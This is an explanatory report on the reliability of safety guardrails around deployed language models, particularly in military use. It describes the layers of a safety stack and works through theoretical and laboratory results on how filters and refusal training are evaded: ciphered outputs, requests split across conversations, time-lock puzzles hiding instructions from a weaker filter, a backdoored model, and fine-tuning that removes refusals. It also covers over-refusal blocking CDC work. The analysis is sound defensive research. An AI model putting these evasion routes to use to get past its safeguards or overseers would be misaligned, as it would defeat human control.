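# How reliable are safety guardrails added to finished language models in military and other high-stakes use?

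## What guardrails are and where they sit around a finished model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until the predictions become good. The developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of desirable answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses some of them. Once training ends, the weights stay the same while people use the model. Court papers in the American litigation of 2026 call this fixed model "static". "Post-deployment" means the period in which the model is in service.

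A guardrail is any safeguard meant to stop a model from producing or doing something unwanted, and a safety stack is all the guardrails around one deployed model. Some guardrails sit in the model's weights, some are separate programs, and others are people or written rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, separates model-level from system-level mitigations in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). The difference matters most when something needs repair, because an operator can replace a filter without touching the model, whereas a flaw in the trained behaviour stays until another model replaces it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's model Claude as one that nobody can update like conventional software, so Anthropic has to train a complete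 replacement.

A model's behaviour varies even when its weights are fixed. Its responses depend on the wording of the question and the documents it is given, and they often differ when the same question is asked twice, because the software usually picks among likely words partly at random. Customers also move to new versions over time. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduced an April 2026 order in which an appeals court noted that the US Department of Defense relies on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude. (The Trump administration calls it the Department of War; this report calls it the Pentagon.) A test result therefore applies only to the version of the model and the stack that were tested.

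Developers combine safeguards because they expect each of them to fail sometimes. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), part of an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term defence-in-depth for combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring. The safeguards are usually compared to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another, an image that Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* takes from the same review. Combining safeguards helps only to the extent that they have different weaknesses.

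### One request, layer by layer

Suppose that a military logistics officer asks a model to read a folder of supplier emails and then order fuel for a convoy.

When the officer logs in, an account check identifies them and determines what they may use. It uses their credentials, and perhaps their location and past conduct, but not the content of their question. The developer runs this check on a public service; elsewhere, the cloud host or the customer's own administrators do.

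The software puts system instructions in front of the officer's message before sending both to the model. The developer or the customer wrote these instructions in advance to set the model's role and limits. They do not check any text, and they work only to the extent that the model follows them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) finds that most input-side defences likewise depend on the model continuing to obey an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text.

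An input classifier then scores the request. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that rates a request or an answer as allowed or not. At this stage it receives only the request, and may not receive all of it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters also check any text inside images or other attachments, and the earlier conversation, since a user can spread a harmful purpose over several turns. The developer, the host and the customer can each run such a filter.

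A guardrail can do more with the score than allow or block a request. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a set-up in which a high score blocks the request, while a middling one lets the model answer but sends the answer to a second check. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for South-East Asian languages and cultures, compared outright blocking with adding a cautionary instruction and with rewriting a harmful answer afterwards. Blocking made responses safer but the system markedly less useful, and the two gentler measures did best overall.

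The next layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. It uses a wider range of information than any other automatic layer because it works from everything the model reads, including emails. The developer finishes this training before release and every copy of the model carries it, so nobody has to run it as a separate system. According to the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has disabled Claude from performing specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and also trains it to conform to a written "constitution" of general principles. A customer can test for the specific prohibitions fairly easily, but it is much harder to predict how a model will weigh helpfulness against harm in a case that nobody specified in advance.

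An activation probe reads a model's intermediate numbers while it computes an answer and estimates whether the exchange is heading toward something forbidden. Only the developer or someone else who holds the weights can attach one, because doing so requires control of the computation. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, probes are often harder to evade than text filters because they draw on the model's own processing, but they need calibration and validation.

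Probes also need little computation. The filters in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In the successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe decides which exchanges go on to a second-stage classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, traces this kind of cascade to 2001 work on object detection, in which a quick first pass rejected the great majority of negative examples and only the doubtful ones received heavier computation.

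This saving carries a risk, because any harmful request that the first stage wrongly clears skips the later stages. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* describes an early version of its defence that used such a gate. The gate's classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The final design instead hardens every request and checks every response.

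An output classifier checks the answer before the officer sees it, and can catch harmful text even when the request looked innocent. Anyone who can run the input filter can also run the output classifier. The classifier can be the same model that wrote the answer. In the layered defence just described, the model rereads its answer without the conversation that led to it, and the system substitutes a refusal if the model judges the answer harmful.

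So far, every check after the login has examined text. To order fuel, the model needs a tool, which is a connection that lets it make other software act, and ordinary access control applies here. The customer, or whoever built the application, decides which systems the model can reach and how much it may spend. The check uses the details of the proposed action, such as the amount of fuel and the depot, but has no information about the reasons for it. Its strength does not depend on a learned judgement about content, because a model with no connection to the ordering system cannot order fuel, whatever anyone writes to it.

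Whoever operates the servers can also log the prompts, answers and actions for later review. Reviewers may find a pattern that no single exchange reveals, but they can't prevent an action already taken, such as sending out a fuel truck. Human approval can prevent it if the software holds the order until a person confirms it. The customer supplies that person, who relies on what the screen shows. When time is short, that may be little more than the model's own summary.

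The contract and the usage policy are the outermost layer. They list what the customer may not do, but they don't detect violations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the policy for Claude Gov, the models Anthropic makes for national-security customers, is a purely contractual limit, which the company has no technical means of enforcing.

### Four kinds of failure

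Most of the layers above were designed to stop outsiders who want help that the rules forbid. These outsiders use jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its guardrails should prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works across many different forbidden requests. Developers look for jailbreaks by red teaming, which means authorised attempts to make a system fail so that they can fix the failures. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the guardrails. This rate is most informative in an adaptive test, where the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Account checks, refusal training, probes and both classifiers are all relevant to stopping outsiders. The contract does little, because outsiders either never signed it or do not care about breaking it.

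*Malicious Use Of Generative AI*, an explainer that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote for Congress in December 2025, concludes that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place, because such systems cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions. It adds that defences need continuous development and significant resources, while developers' incentives favour performance. The document is a short survey, which GAO notes is not an audit product. It gives no failure rates, so its conclusion is compatible with misuse succeeding once in ten attempts or once in a million. To show that a system is safe enough for a stated use, a developer has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

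An authorised user who breaks the rules is hard to stop for a different reason. The account check has already let that user in, and the forbidden work may look exactly like the permitted work. The policy for Pentagon users of Claude allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. A request to summarise ten thousand messages could be either. The text may not show who wrote the messages or under what authority they were collected, and then no classifier can recover that information. Enforcement has to rely mostly on logs, a second person's approval and the contract.

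Bad data can mislead a model even when its user is honest. One of the supplier emails might contain a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the model reads, which the model then follows as if its user had given it. A classifier may find such an instruction if it is set up to check the emails as well as the officer's request. Mislabeled data is harder to detect. If last year's list of depots carries this year's date, there is no suspicious wording to find. Limits on the model's tools cap the damage in both cases, and human approval helps if the approver has an independent source to check against.

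Finally, the model may make a mistake or act wrongly without being prompted to. It might order petrol for diesel trucks, or cancel another unit's delivery to free a tanker. Filters for forbidden subjects don't catch these errors, because no forbidden subject appears, and refusal training is mostly irrelevant. The remaining safeguards are tool limits, approval, later review and testing before deployment. Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare because of this kind of failure. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company believed Claude could not yet carry out the task reliably, given the consequences of a mistake.

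The fourfold division is finer than the common one. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. Misuse covers both outsiders and rule-breaking users, malfunction covers the erring model, and planted data partly fits both.

Guardrails also sometimes block legitimate requests, an error called a false refusal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A restriction that makes sense for the general public had interfered with the agency's work on disease. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fit the model to the agency's mission. The D.C. Circuit observed that restrictions built into Claude had stopped tasks for government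 users more than once.

### A public chatbot, a classified cloud, a customer's own device

Which layers are present, and who can adjust them, depends on where the weights are running.

| Layer | Public chatbot | Classified cloud | Customer's own device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Developer | Host and customer | Whoever controls the device |
| System instructions | Developer or application builder | Customer or its contractor | Customer, who can rewrite them |
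| Input and output classifiers | Developer | Depends on the agreement | Only if the customer installs them and leaves them on |
| Refusal training | Present | Present, sometimes in a government version | Present, unless the holder retrains the model |
| Activation probe | Developer | Depends on the agreement | Possible, in the customer's hands |
| Tool limits | Developer and user | Customer | Customer |
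| Logging and review | Developer | Host or customer; the developer may have no access | Local, if anyone collects the logs |
| Human approval | User | Customer | Customer, while a person is present or the link holds |
| Contract and usage policy | Developer can close the account | Developer may be unable to observe a breach | Licence terms, with little means of tracing a breach |

The developer of a public chatbot has the traffic, filters and accounts on its own servers. Commercial Claude runs with safeguards that detect, in real time, activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene.

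Much of that is missing in the classified cloud where Claude Gov runs. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a limited monitor there records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic says more broadly that it cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes or other runtime monitoring after deployment. Anthropic is a party to the case, but the court also found no evidence of any technical means by which it could reach a deployed model. The Pentagon and its hosts must therefore do the continuous monitoring that GAO asks of developers. Their main opportunity comes before use, when they test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real applications and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses.

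Using a classified network does not by itself require this division of labour. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safety stack and updates the classifiers. The deployment excludes "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field.

On such a device, say a laptop at a forward base or the computer in a drone, the customer holds the weights and everything around them. The copied model keeps its refusal training. A sealed device may protect that training from tampering, but anyone with full access to the weights can train it away. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, summarising the International AI Safety Report 2026, identifies misuse as hardest to prevent and trace in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A conscientious customer can still rebuild part of the stack locally,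 for example with the self-checking design in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. That design's results differed sharply between the two models tested, so a customer who changes the model has to test the stack again.

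## What theory says an added safeguard can and cannot guarantee

Testing a stack again after every change shows only how it handled the inputs the testers tried. A proof could cover every input that meets its assumptions, including those nobody thought of. Theorists, however, have mostly proved that, under stated conditions, some harmful input must get through, or some model exists for which no filter of a given kind works. These worst-case results do not measure how often real attackers succeed or how much effort success takes, so their practical importance depends on how closely the conditions match a real system.

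### Filtering by meaning

Most classifiers filter text by its meaning. A simpler filter checks only its form, for instance by blocking any text that contains a listed word. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) treats both as a function f that returns a text x unchanged if x is in the set P of permitted texts, and otherwise returns a permitted substitute such as a refusal.

The argument about program code uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs do rather than how they are written. For any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. In symbols, if 𝒫 is a nontrivial set of permitted behaviours, then {⟨M⟩ : L(M) ∈ 𝒫} is undecidable, where ⟨M⟩ is the text of a program M and L(M) is the set of inputs that M accepts. Whether code can act as a virus is a question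 of this kind, so no filter can answer it correctly for every program that a model might read or write.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. Even where it does apply, a filter can still be right about nearly all the programs it meets, or it can block every program that it cannot verify. Blocking all unverified programs lets no prohibited ones through, but it also refuses some that are acceptable.

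A further theorem in the same paper does hold for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can re-encode its answer using any reversible transformation the user specifies. It also assumes that a forbidden text stays forbidden after re-encoding if the recipient can decode it, just as an encrypted weapon design is still a weapon design to anyone with the key. Under these assumptions, a consistent output filter must permit either every text up to the length limit or none of them.

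The proof assumes that the filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text, some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text into it. A filter that receives only the answer cannot rule out that the user knows how to reverse that transformation. It would therefore have to forbid the permitted text too, which contradicts the assumption.

This standard is so demanding that even a weather report is suspect, since some cipher maps a weapon design onto it. A real attacker has to choose the cipher before the answer exists, and the encoded answer will usually look scrambled, so a filter has grounds to block it. Models also make mistakes in complicated transformations, although a model that can run code makes fewer. The strict result does not cover a filter that checks the request and the answer together, and Glukhov and colleagues did not consider activation probes.

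Their remaining argument applies to filters that check a text's form as well as those that check its meaning. A forbidden text may consist of permitted pieces and a structure that joins them. If a user obtains the pieces in separate conversations, a filter that checks one conversation at a time will not block them. A fuel order, a route and a departure time may each be harmless but together disclose an operation. In principle, even a filter that allows only two different answers can leak any text a little at a time.

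However, the user must already know the structure and which pieces to request, which may be most of the difficulty. For example, someone who can assemble a forbidden text from single letters already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues therefore want the risk assessed case by case, with particular care where a software tool might assemble the pieces. They recommend treating the whole problem as one of computer security and controlling what untrusted users and inputs can reach. None of their theorems weakens such controls, because the controls do not judge content.

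### Behaviour that training makes rare

Refusal training works inside the model, so arguments about separate filters do not settle how reliable it is. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask what happens when training makes an unwanted behaviour very unlikely but does not remove it. They describe the trained model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

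P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt is entered. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem requires that α is above zero, that P₋ has an average score of at most some negative number γ whatever the prompt, and that P₋ differs from P₊ by more than β per sentence in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

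Under these conditions, for any ε > 0, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

This happens because a model continues the text it has been given. A sentence typical of P₋ is evidence that the text comes from P₋, and each such sentence multiplies the odds of that component by roughly e^β. A small α makes the starting odds low, but the odds grow exponentially with the number of sentences, so the prompt length an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

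Wolf and colleagues estimated that, for Meta's Llama models, β is between 5 and 20 and log 1/α is between 18 and 30, which gives the ill-behaved component a weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. With ε = 0.1, the prompt needed to elicit the behaviour is about one to seven sentences long across those ranges. Making the behaviour another million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences, even at β = 5. The paper also analyses two added safeguards. Placing a fixed cautionary text before the user's message raises the necessary prompt length in proportion to the length of that text. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β sentences, or about 1.4 for a thousand answers at β = 5.

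The experiments support the mechanism more than the numbers. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to show the unwanted behaviour and used that as a stand-in. The fitted curve predicted that the original chat model would lose its good behaviour after three sentences, and it did so after about that many. But they tested traits such as agreeableness and anti-immigration views. To produce a working weapon design, a model must have accurate knowledge as well as comply with the request, and the theorem covers only the model's tendency to produce badly scored sentences.

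It is also an open question whether a real model divides into two such components. If training removes a behaviour completely, α is zero and the theorem does not apply. Where it does apply, it describes a model without separate filters, and an input classifier may block the kind of prompt it requires. Wolf and colleagues point out that better training lengthens the necessary prompt, so a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. By their figures, that limit would be a few sentences, which is too short for an officer who needs a folder of emails summarised.

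### A filter weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an input classifier can reliably block such prompts. The classifier usually has much less computing power than the model it protects, and the paper proves that this gap can be enough to defeat it.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The maker picks two large prime numbers p and q, multiplies them to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution is

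r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after squaring r again and again, t times, and dividing by n. Anyone who knows p and q can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, must do the t squarings one after another, and extra processors do not help. An attacker can therefore lock a harmful instruction inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not.

Under the theorem, for any model M and any source G of varied, innocent prompts, there is a modified model M′ and an adversarial source G′ of disguised harmful prompts. M′ treats a prompt from G′ almost exactly as M would treat the harmful instruction inside it. On innocent prompts, M′ nearly always behaves just like M. For some constant ε between 0 and 1, no filter whose running time is o(t^ε), meaning it grows more slowly than t^ε, can tell the two sources apart with more than a small advantage. Such a filter must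 then let the harmful prompts through or block the innocent ones too.

M′ is an artificial model that looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues accept that such behaviour may be "contrived", but say that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real losses. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network that took more than $60 million, though one case does not show how often this happens. Because M′ would pass nearly any test that used ordinary prompts, the theorem is most relevant to a buyer who distrusts the supplier and cannot inspect the model. The theorem is weaker evidence about a model whose developer is trying to make it safe.

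The theorem also depends on how much less computation the filter uses than the model. A filter that uses a fixed fraction of the model's computation, as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers did, eventually exceeds any bound of the form t^ε, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem does not cover activation probes either, because they read the model's signals after the model has done the heavy computation. This does not prove that probes succeed.

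Ball and colleagues prove stronger results for the case where the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or the model has a published key, no filter that runs in polynomial time can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. Polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for a practical computation. A parallel theorem on output filters shows that for every model M there is a model M′ and a standard of harm under which M′ produces harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from M's answers. This theorem concerns harm that is hard to judge from the text, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

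### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

All but one of these proofs assume that certain problems are hard, which mathematicians believe but have not proved. If someone found a fast way to factor n, a filter could recover p and q and solve the puzzle as quickly as the attacker made it. Several results that AI systems produced in autumn 2026 make these assumptions worth checking.

The proofs by Ball and colleagues do not use the exponential-time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables, for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time, for a formula with m clauses, as (n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n). This still grows faster than any polynomial, so one-way functions, which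 are easy to compute and hard to reverse, may still exist. The shared-key theorem assumes only that they do.

A disclosure in December bears more directly on the puzzle itself. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, so outside experts have tried to infer them from new advice by the US National Security Agency. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suspects the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. RSA, which is based on products of two primes, seemed less affected because the agency still accepts it as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, considers this weak evidence because the agency's earlier guidance already specified RSA with long keys. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*,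 quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who received a briefing and tells readers to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

As of December 5, 2026, no published result had broken the assumption behind the time-lock theorem, but there was a real possibility that an unpublished one had weakened it. A modest weakness would only require the attacker to use larger primes, but a fast general method of factoring would invalidate this proof. Quantum algorithms provide such a method in principle, but nobody has yet built a large enough quantum computer.

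Other time-lock puzzles might replace this one. Cryptographers have built some from a problem on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem holds for these puzzles, since their proof needs puzzles that look random. Lattice-based cryptography also came into question in the autumn, after Anthropic published an attack on some structured lattices. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, replies that the attack needs astronomical quantum resources and does not affect unstructured lattices. Goldwasser co-wrote the filtering paper and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

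The theorem for a model with a published key assumes only that some secure public-key encryption exists, and Anthropic and OpenAI state that their findings do not affect the official post-quantum standards. The exception mentioned above is the simplest shared-key construction, which hides a single harmful prompt with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. It needs no hardness assumption, so no discovery in cryptography could let a filter defeat it. If the other proofs failed, that would not show that filters work.

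### Certificates for a classifier

A developer might still hope to prove something positive about one particular classifier. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues attempted this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026). They trained three classifiers to detect toxic language, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. BERT and GPT-2 are small and old, while Llama-3.1-8B is closer in size to a filter that a company might deploy.

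A classifier of this type converts a text into a long list of numbers x, and its last layer turns the list into a score σ(w·x + b). The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and always rises when its input rises. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 harmful texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points, with lower limits lᵢ and upper limits uᵢ. The lowest score in the box must lie at one corner, where the value before squeezing is

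z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If σ(z_min) exceeds the blocking threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the box, and one short calculation has covered infinitely many possible inputs.

No classifier passed. Every box contained a hole, a point that the classifier would wrongly allow, and dividing the harmful points among several smaller boxes did not help. A hole may not correspond to any text, because a box encloses a lot of empty space, and nobody can convert a point back into words to check. Kezins and colleagues therefore checked the original examples and confirmed that the failures were real, finding known harmful texts with scores as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below every threshold. But the single box enclosed all 10,000 examples, so one misclassified example was enough to make it fail, and an ordinary test on the same texts would have found that example.

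The paper also offers a softer certificate. It fits a smooth probability distribution to the harmful points and calculates how much of that distribution the classifier blocks. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the classifier blocked 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. This ranking doesn't match ordinary testing, where GPT-2 was the worst of the three at separating harmful from harmless texts and Llama was the best, catching all 100 harmful texts in the evaluation set. The percentages seem to depend heavily on how well a simple distribution fits each model's internal representation, so they shouldn't be taken as detection rates.

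Lowering the threshold raised BERT's certified share to 100%, but the paper's precision and recall figures imply that BERT then blocked 59 of 100 harmless texts, up from 6. For GPT-2, the certified share rose to 98%, and the number of harmless texts blocked rose from 25 to 83 of 100. A guarantee obtained this way would make the filter useless in practice because it would block too many harmless texts. The guarantee would also cover only toxicity and only the classifier's last layer. Commercial classifiers may do better, but Kezins and colleagues did not test any.

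### Several imperfect layers

Because no single layer is guaranteed to work, the reliability of a stack depends heavily on how its layers' failures combine. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that each layer still misses 10% of attacks, but 5% of attacks defeat every layer for a shared reason. The layers' other failures are independent. About 5% of attacks now get through, fifty times as many as before, but testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases.

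| Number of layers | Attacks that get through if all failures are independent | Attacks that get through if 5% defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

In the right-hand column, the third and fourth layers add almost no protection. Halving the shared weakness would help more than adding any number of layers that have it.

Safeguards can easily end up sharing weaknesses. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will tend to miss the same things. Text in a cipher may get past every filter that reads text, and a harmful request split into harmless pieces across separate conversations gets past every filter that checks one conversation at a time. Every automatic layer lacks context that isn't in the text, such as an analyst's legal authority for a search. A person who approves an action after reading only the model's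 summary can repeat the model's mistake. Limits on the tools a model can use are more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the other layers' failures.

The probability that an attack gets past three layers is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), where A, B and C are the events that the first, second and third layers miss it. The second factor is the second layer's miss rate on attacks that got past the first. Testers can measure it only by running the layers together, as the laboratory tests of whole stacks do. They also need an adaptive attacker, because such an attacker will look for the weakness the layers share, and the 5% of attacks that work may soon become most of the attacks tried.

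Adding layers also increases false refusals. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests, independently of one another, together they block about 3% (1 − 0.99³). A task that needs 100 such requests would then have a 95% chance of at least one wrongful block. Extra layers can therefore make a stack both safer and harder to use, and if the layers share weaknesses, they may add refusals but very little safety.

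### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For the independent three-layer stack, p is 0.1%. A thousand attempts then succeed at least once with a probability of about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
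|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

An attacker's success rate per attempt therefore means little unless we also know how many attempts the attacker can make. Software can make a thousand attempts quickly, so a stack that does very well in a test of single attempts may fail within hours. A series of trials without any failure also does not show that the success rate is zero.

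Real attempts are rarely independent. If a filter always recognises a type of request, repeating that request a thousand times achieves nothing, and the formula overstates the danger. The formula understates the danger if the attacker learns from each refusal, because p then rises. Learning is more valuable against a fixed model, since a method that works today will probably keep working until someone changes the model or its filters.

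Account checks and logging can lower an attacker's overall chance of success even though they don't stop any single attempt. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, and that each failed attempt has a one-in-ten chance of getting the account closed. The chance of a success before the account closes is p / (p + 0.1(1 − p)), or about 1%. To get back to a 63% chance, the attacker would need about a hundred accounts. On a public service, that may only cost money. On a classified network, where every account belongs to a known person, it would be very hard if someone reads the logs. These measures don't help on a captured device, because whoever holds the weights can make as many attempts as the hardware allows without anyone noticing.

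## Laboratory tests of refusal training and single filters

Anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, and laboratories have found that this often takes little retraining. Refusal training uses far less data than the earlier training that taught the model chemistry, biology and programming. It rewards the model for declining certain requests, which can change what the model tends to write without removing the knowledge it would need to answer.

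### The knowledge behind a refusal

Researchers had described this gap by 2023. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A 2023 paper, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), compares its effect to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay largely intact, so a little more fine-tuning brings them back. Researchers in 2024 called refusals shallow because the training behind them had mostly changed the first few words of an answer.

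Those findings concern models that are now several generations old, and developers have since tried deeper changes. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal signals on harmful examples no longer resemble the original ones, while its signals on harmless examples stay the same. Latent adversarial training disturbs the internal signals to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model to behave well anyway. According to the literature that O'Brien and colleagues survey, attackers could still undo the existing techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps (small adjustments of the weights) or fewer.

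Users of a hosted model usually have no access to its weights, but the knowledge that remains in the model after refusal training still matters. If a jailbreak overcomes that training, the answer can be as competent as the model's other output.

More elaborate training methods have not closed the gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one version of the model on safety principles and another for capability, then using both to teach the final model. Beam's developers also filtered sexual material and sensitive personal data out of the original training text, but left filters tailored to individual harms for future work. The safety teacher therefore mainly influences how Beam uses what it learned from the rest of that text.

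### Removing the material from the training data

A model that never learns dangerous information doesn't have to be trained to withhold it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They tried to keep the models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. A program searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen". The stricter filter removed any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a classifier to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

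The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Unrelated abilities did not measurably decline. However, these were small models not trained to hold a conversation, and the researchers stopped training a model once it scored 50% on a public set of four-choice biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. The questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so the scores are weak evidence about the ability to build a weapon.

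The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences in the paper stopped an attacker who could both retrain the model and give it documents. This matters a great deal for intelligence work, which is mostly reading documents, because a model connected to an archive of weapons files can look up information that its developers left out of its training data.

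Removing knowledge from a model is also hard to reverse when a customer has a legitimate need for it. When Claude's refusals interfered with disease research at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic could adjust the model to suit the agency's mission. If the model had never learned the biology, it would have needed further training or documents to draw on.

Choosing what to remove from training data is also difficult. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading developers use basic data filtering, but unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Filtering whole documents means either losing good data or keeping the unwanted passages, so the paper proposes filtering individual tokens.

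In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights, which provided a comparison with and without removal. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the base model had already learned from its original text before Moonshot made any cuts.

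According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that its model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the later training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the ability to security material in the mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability beyond what already existed.

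Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, which gives a model three attempts to run code of its choice by exploiting a recently disclosed flaw. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Maier considers the comparison rare and useful, but the reduction modest.

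Government tests support the same conclusion. In a joint British and American evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. The UK's AI Security Institute then tested K3's successor. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, it reported that on three new simulated networks the trimmed model matched Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic had released in June.

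There are at least two possible reasons why removal worked so much less well here than in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot made its cuts late, after the base model had already been trained on any security material in its original text. Hacking may also depend more on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept, and less on particular facts than biology does. Training a model from the beginning without security material would help distinguish between these explanations. In either case, removal does little to prevent misuse that needs only ordinary skills, such as summarising the messages of people whom an agency may not lawfully monitor.

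### From a score to a decision

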